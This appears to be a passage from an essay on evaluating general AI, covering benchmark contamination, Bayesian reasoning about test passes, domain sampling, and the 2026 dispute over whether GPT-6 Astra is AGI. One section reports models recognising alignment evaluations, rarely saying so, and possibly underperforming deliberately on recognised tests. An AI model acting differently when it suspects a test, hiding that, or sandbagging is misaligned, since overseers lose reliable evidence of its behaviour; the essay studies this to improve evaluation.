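Newly written questions can still resemble what a model saw in training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes between copied questions, new questions based on material in the training data, and new questions that follow a pattern the model has seen many times. The paper recommends changing names and numbers and adding irrelevant details, then reporting scores on both the original and altered questions.

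New questions seem to reduce memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used software to write new questions, then tested whether three leading models could fill in parts of the questions that they shouldn't have been able to work out. The models succeeded much less often than on existing benchmarks. They still succeeded sometimes, possibly because some questions followed predictable patterns.

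### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that someone is testing it. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks how a model behaves when it has a chance to do something harmful. If the model behaves better because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

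Whether a model recognises a test matters less when the test is meant to measure what the model can do. A student who knows they're taking an exam can still show real knowledge. The exception is a model that deliberately underperforms on tests it recognises.

Outsiders usually can't see when a model has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Anthropic can look for signs of this recognition inside its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's judgement that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the model's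 behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with this. An examiner without that access can at least make some tasks look like ordinary customer requests and compare the results with those from an obvious test.

### What a pass is worth

Passing a test is strong evidence that a system is general-purpose only if general systems pass much more often than narrow ones. Suppose 20 of 100 unidentified systems are general-purpose and 80 are narrow. If 90 per cent of the general systems and 5 per cent of the narrow ones pass a new test, that makes 18 general passes and 4 narrow ones, so a system that passes has an 82 per cent chance of being general.

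Developers then start training narrow systems for the test, and 60 per cent of those systems pass. Now 48 narrow systems pass along with the same 18 general ones, so the chance that a passing system is general drops to 27 per cent. The table also shows what happens if the test is still new but a poor harness halves the general systems' pass rate. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | General systems that pass (of 20) | Narrow systems that pass (of 80) | Chance of being general after a pass | Chance of being general after a failure |
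|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test | 18 | 4 | 82% | 3% |
| Narrow systems trained for it | 18 | 48 | 27% | 6% |
| New test, poor harness | 9 | 4 | 69% | 13% |

This is Bayes' rule, which one can also write in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of general systems ÷ pass rate of narrow systems)

The odds that a system is general start at 20 to 80, or one to four. A pass on the new test multiplies them by 90 ÷ 5 = 18, but once narrow systems are trained for the test, a pass multiplies them by only 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. The test loses most of its value even though the general systems have not changed. The poor harness weakens the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a pass. A system that fails with the poor harness is over four times as likely to be general as one that fails with a good harness.

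An examiner can estimate how often general and narrow systems pass a test by trying it on known examples of each. The narrow examples should include some trained specifically to pass, since otherwise the test will seem to distinguish the two kinds better than it does. After a system passes, a test in a different domain adds much more evidence than repeating the same test, because a narrow system trained for that test will probably pass it again.

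### How many tasks, from how many domains

Suppose a regulator wants to show that a model is competent in at least 90 per cent of the domains on a long list. It picks domains at random and tests the model in each. If the model were competent in exactly 90 per cent of them, its chance of passing k domains in a row would be 0.9ᵏ, which first falls below 5 per cent when k is 29. So 29 passes in a row support the claim, with the usual 5 per cent risk of error. Fourteen passes in a row support a claim of 80 per cent, and five support a claim of 50 per cent.

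Burden and colleagues propose testing four domains. Passing in all four wouldn't support even the claim that a system would pass in half of all domains. They also chose the domains deliberately rather than at random, so this kind of calculation can't extend the results to other domains.

The regulator also needs enough tasks in each domain to tell a competent model from a poor one. Say a competent model solves 70 per cent of a domain's tasks and a poor one solves 40 per cent. With 30 tasks and a pass mark of 17, the competent model passes about 96 per cent of the time and the poor one about 5 per cent.

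Even a model that is competent in every domain would then pass all 29 less than a third of the time, because its small chances of failing each one by bad luck add up. Testing more domains and allowing a few failures is fairer. With 50 domains and up to five failures, the regulator can still claim competence in at least 80 per cent of the list, and a model that is competent in every domain will almost always qualify. This test would need 1,500 tasks. That is practical for short questions, since ADeLe already has more than 16,000, but very expensive for freelance projects that people have to mark. The Remote Labor Index averages only about ten projects per category, which is too few to judge most categories separately.

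If the budget allows only 1,000 tasks, it is better to spread them across many domains, because results within a domain tend to be alike. A standard formula estimates how many independent tasks a sample is worth:

effective number of tasks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of tasks, m is the number in each domain, and ρ (rho) measures how alike results within a domain are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, 1,000 tasks from four domains count as only about 20 independent tasks, while 1,000 tasks from 50 domains count as about 208. Repeated attempts at one question aren't independent either, so Starace ran each question three times and grouped the three results when calculating margins of error.

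A random draw needs a list, which brings back the difficulty of deciding what counts as one task. One option is the 300 or so broader groups of tasks in the US government's database of occupations, with the physical ones removed. A claim of 80 per cent would then apply only to that list. The regulator should draw the 50 domains after the developer has finished the model, so that the developer can't prepare for just those. A developer could still prepare for the whole list, but a model that had learned to do most of it competently would be general-purpose anyway.

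## The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In 2026, people who knew the test results well disagreed about whether the results showed that AGI had arrived. In February, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI already existed. In September, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia made similar claims about GPT-6 Astra. Expert opinion is useful evidence when outsiders can't check the facts. Here most of the facts are public and the experts disagree, so their arguments matter more than how many experts take each side.

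### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They divide this into breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (doing well in each). They give no exact threshold and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

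We infer that a colleague is intelligent from what she says and does, because intelligence explains her behaviour better than the alternatives. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and Chen and colleagues want to apply it to machines. Johnson, writing for the researchers' university, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, where GPT-4.5 had already passed as human in 73 per cent of games. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues say leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because so few people reach it.

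The case for AGI is strong if models are compared with individual people, but weak if they are compared with people collectively. Hardly anyone can do almost all the tasks that people can do, since most translators can't prove theorems and most mathematicians can't translate Finnish. Chen, the lead author, concludes that models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans" have it, which is a much easier standard to meet. The best model in November 2026 completed 41 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, well short of what professionals can do between them. Probably no single freelancer could complete that many, because the projects include animations, floor plans and web games.

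### Their answers to objections

Critics say that a system without a body can't be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it biased to count the human ability to control a body. They could avoid this problem by limiting the definition to tasks that don't require movement, but then meeting the definition would not show that a system could pass the coffee test.

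They accept that models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, replies that general intelligence may require forming new goals when circumstances change. This seems to be a dispute about what "general intelligence" means. In Legg and Hutter's formula, for instance, the environment supplies the rewards and the agent never has to choose a goal. An employer who wants a machine to notice problems unprompted would still need to test for that separately.

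Another objection is that models lack a "world model", an internal picture of how things work. Chen and colleagues say that to have one, a model needs only to be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. An examiner with black-box access can test this by asking, for example, what would happen to a stack of plates if someone removed the bottom one.

Models also make things up. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and often state them confidently. That shows that errors don't rule out intelligence, but one reader at Daily Nous noticed that models' errors differ in kind from people's. A philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics she is shaky on, and most of her mistakes will be on those topics, whereas a model's mistakes are harder to predict. An examiner can measure this by asking a model how sure it is of each answer and comparing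 that with how often it is right.

One objection is that children learn from far less text than models do. Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The comparison holds if intelligence means what a system can do now, but not under Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. Astra is a difficult case for both sides because it needed an enormous amount of training but then learned new games in fewer moves than most people.

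The best-known objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text and must therefore fail on new problems. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on another philosophy blog, some commenters with technical backgrounds argued that models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen. One contributor replied that there are so many possible inputs that almost anything new lies outside the examples, so the distinction between interpolating and going beyond them is hard to apply. Astra's success on the secret ARC-AGI-3 games is also evidence against the claim that models must fail on new problems, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar its practice material was to those games.

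### Whether knowing how a model works changes the inference

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models aren't comparable "black boxes". Vannacci argues that we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation of human behaviour, because we don't fully know how the mind produces it. But we know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism already explains what they do, so establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

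No machine could meet that condition, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, however intelligent it is. People would also stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing that a model predicts tokens tells you very little about how it solves a particular equation, just as knowing that neurons pass signals tells you little about how a person solves one. Bergen, one of the four academics, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

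The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better version of the objection in both blog discussions. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says we have to use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A glance is usually enough to identify real fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if you learned that many people had been making convincing fakes. Similarly, when we judge intelligence, we know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers trained language models on a huge amount of human writing.

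Bayes' rule shows how much the starting odds matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that an adult stranger is generally intelligent are 99 to 1 before she says anything, and that intelligent speakers are twice as likely as others to get through a short chat. After the chat the odds are 198 to 1. If the odds for an unfamiliar machine start at 1 to 10, reaching the same figure takes evidence about a thousand times as strong as the chat. Chen and colleagues are right that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, but this isn't a double standard, because most of our confidence about the stranger came from knowing that she was a person.

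Maudlin goes further and says that no output alone could convince him, because a big enough look-up table could produce the same output. Block made the same argument, and Shieber's reply that no such table could fit in the universe still holds. An examiner who knows about a model's training should demand more tasks and less familiar ones, but success on enough of them can still be strong evidence.

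### The charge of begging the question

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that Chen and colleagues assume what they need to prove. If "cognitive" tasks are the ones that require intelligence, their definition is circular. He says it is also too broad, because a clever imitation would satisfy it. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as yellow metal can't use that definition to rule out pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He considers mathematics and science results of that ability, not the ability itself.

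Chen and colleagues could easily answer the charge of circularity by listing the tasks, and they partly do. The pyrite objection is more serious because a list of achievements can't show whether a machine understands anything if understanding is something beyond those achievements.

Feser thinks he can settle it. He compares AI to a stage magician, whose methods can only ever produce an illusion of magic, however good the act gets. Computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meanings, so on his account they can only simulate thought. But neurons also respond to physical and chemical signals, and most scientists believe that they somehow produce thought. To say that computers can't do the same is to assume the conclusion, which is what he accuses the others of. (Feser can escape this, because he doesn't believe that matter alone explains the human intellect either.)

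The comparison with magic also fails for a lot of mental work. The magician doesn't really saw his assistant in half, but a machine's proof is real if it passes a checker. Feser adds that programs sometimes get "tripped up" in ways that reveal a lack of understanding, yet he says fixing those errors would only make the simulation more convincing. If failures count against intelligence and successes can't count for it, no test result could change his mind. His argument may be right about the nature of thought, but it doesn't give examiners anything to measure.

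### Whether the meaning of AGI has shifted

The blog post *Turing cycles* criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use AGI to mean something close to superintelligence, so the label makes readers think of Commander Data from *Star Trek*. The post also says that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities, so the answer to the question in their article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

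Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, think the standard for AGI has instead become weaker. They say AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that their opponents have replaced this with high benchmark scores. They cite Legg and Hutter as a source for the original meaning.

The term's history partly supports both complaints. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a little-noticed paper on automated weapons and technological risk. Shane Legg suggested it as a book title around 2001. By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", and the book's contributors wanted a name for machines with general abilities. Musser,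 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who says that generality is separate from level of ability. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago. Ben Goertzel, another of the term's pioneers, disagrees. He has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

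Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour doesn't reveal the process behind it. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even new ones, without being able to reason flexibly about anything else. In a study of news outlets, language models often rated reliability as people did, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin and the models mostly didn't. The second example weakens their argument, because the researchers found this difference by looking at more of the models' behaviour.

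Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks and that the open problems AI had solved were mostly minor. By November 2026, METR's time horizon for software work had reached 27 hours, and AI had settled several famous mathematical problems. Their complaint about reliability is less dated, since time horizons are still far shorter when a model has to succeed nearly every time.

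A survey's answer can change by decades when the question describes nearly the same thing in different words. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert forecasts with a median of 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. These forecasts predate the models of 2026, so the dates are a poor guide now, but the gap still shows how much the forecasts depend on the definition.

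### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. 虎嗅网 reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

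Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used in its training (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. TechSpot (2026) remarks that both declarations sounded like sales pitches for chips.

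A financial interest in a claim is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. Huang's chip count is weak evidence even of training compute, because it doesn't include how long the chips ran. Brockman could have offered better evidence by publishing whether Astra practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and letting others check. OpenAI knows the answer, and it is the main thing outsiders would need to know to judge how well Astra learns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

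Two Australian researchers criticised the claims in the same article. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked what "smarter than humans" means if nobody specifies which humans, which tasks and which tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. One such failure wouldn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence, since people have odd blind spots too. Walsh did, however, say what would prove him wrong, and neither executive did.

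Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. That may be true of some benchmarks, but it doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because the foundation, not OpenAI, wrote the prompt.

Defenders of the claims can be vague as well. The consultancy Forrester says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that AGI will come in four stages and that the first has begun. In that stage, a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. A system can meet this definition by working in only one domain, so the definition doesn't require generality.

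### Astra against the older tests

AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, responded on 10 September that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed, stressing that none is generally accepted.

Astra has taken few of the proposed tests. For Turing's game and the Lovelace test, the comparison includes only evidence from earlier GPT models. The coffee and robot-student tests require a robot, and Astra doesn't seem to have attempted either. The ten-task bet runs until the end of 2027, although Marcus pointed to its criteria when he answered Huang. The closest result to Nilsson's employment test came two months later, when Astra completed 20.8 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Astra has a near-perfect score on only one proposed test, ARC-AGI-3, and only when using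 OpenAI's own memory features.

Astra's other results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Together with its scores on business workflows and chart reading, these figures are good evidence that Astra is general-purpose, but they don't show that it matches people at most cognitive tasks.

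### A procedure for judging such claims

Instead of adding another definition, Aguilera Briones proposes a way to check whether a definition is clear enough to settle a public argument. It rates each one low, partial or high on five questions:

- Could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
- Does the definition require breadth, over tasks chosen in advance or conditions the system hasn't prepared for?
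- Does it say whether the system must act on its own or may wait for instructions?
- Does it say whom or what the system has to match?
- Would the same rule give comparable results from year to year?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. There is no total score, because adding up the ratings would hide the disagreements.

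The paper applies this to an invented but familiar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery also uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard, but it requires a system to match that adult in all ten abilities, while the claim requires only "many" tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim succeeded only if one accepted the looser standard.

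Huang's statement would rate low on all five questions because it included no definition, so anyone testing it has to supply one. The table applies the paper's main kinds of definition to Astra, using evidence from September to November 2026.

| What would count as AGI | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many cognitive tasks | Very high scores in mathematics and several other fields | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
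| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 20.8% of freelance projects completed | Not shown, and unlikely |
| Matching skilled adults at most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind's levels) | No full comparison with skilled adults | Undecided |
| Matching a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | No published score | Undecided |
| Learning new skills as efficiently as people | Fewer moves than the human median on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Yes for those games, not shown for other skills |

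OpenAI's charter is the natural definition to use for testing Brockman's claim, because it is his own company's. It describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The paper rates this definition partial on every question. For example, it compares systems with human workers but doesn't specify how to count occupations or how much supervision is allowed. The audit is less favourable, because OpenAI wrote the definition, benefits from the verdict and controls any revision. Even so, the definition is clear enough to show that Brockman offered the wrong kind of evidence. He pointed to ARC-AGI-3 and to how fast Astra uses a computer, and neither shows that Astra does most paid work better than people.

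The procedure has its own weaknesses. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and says that independent raters still need to try it. Some of the ratings look generous. For instance, the learning-efficiency definition gets a "high" for requiring breadth, although a tiny network solved 44 per cent of the first ARC puzzles and could do nothing else. The rating covers only what a definition requires, so an examiner must separately check whether the test can tell a general system from a narrow one.
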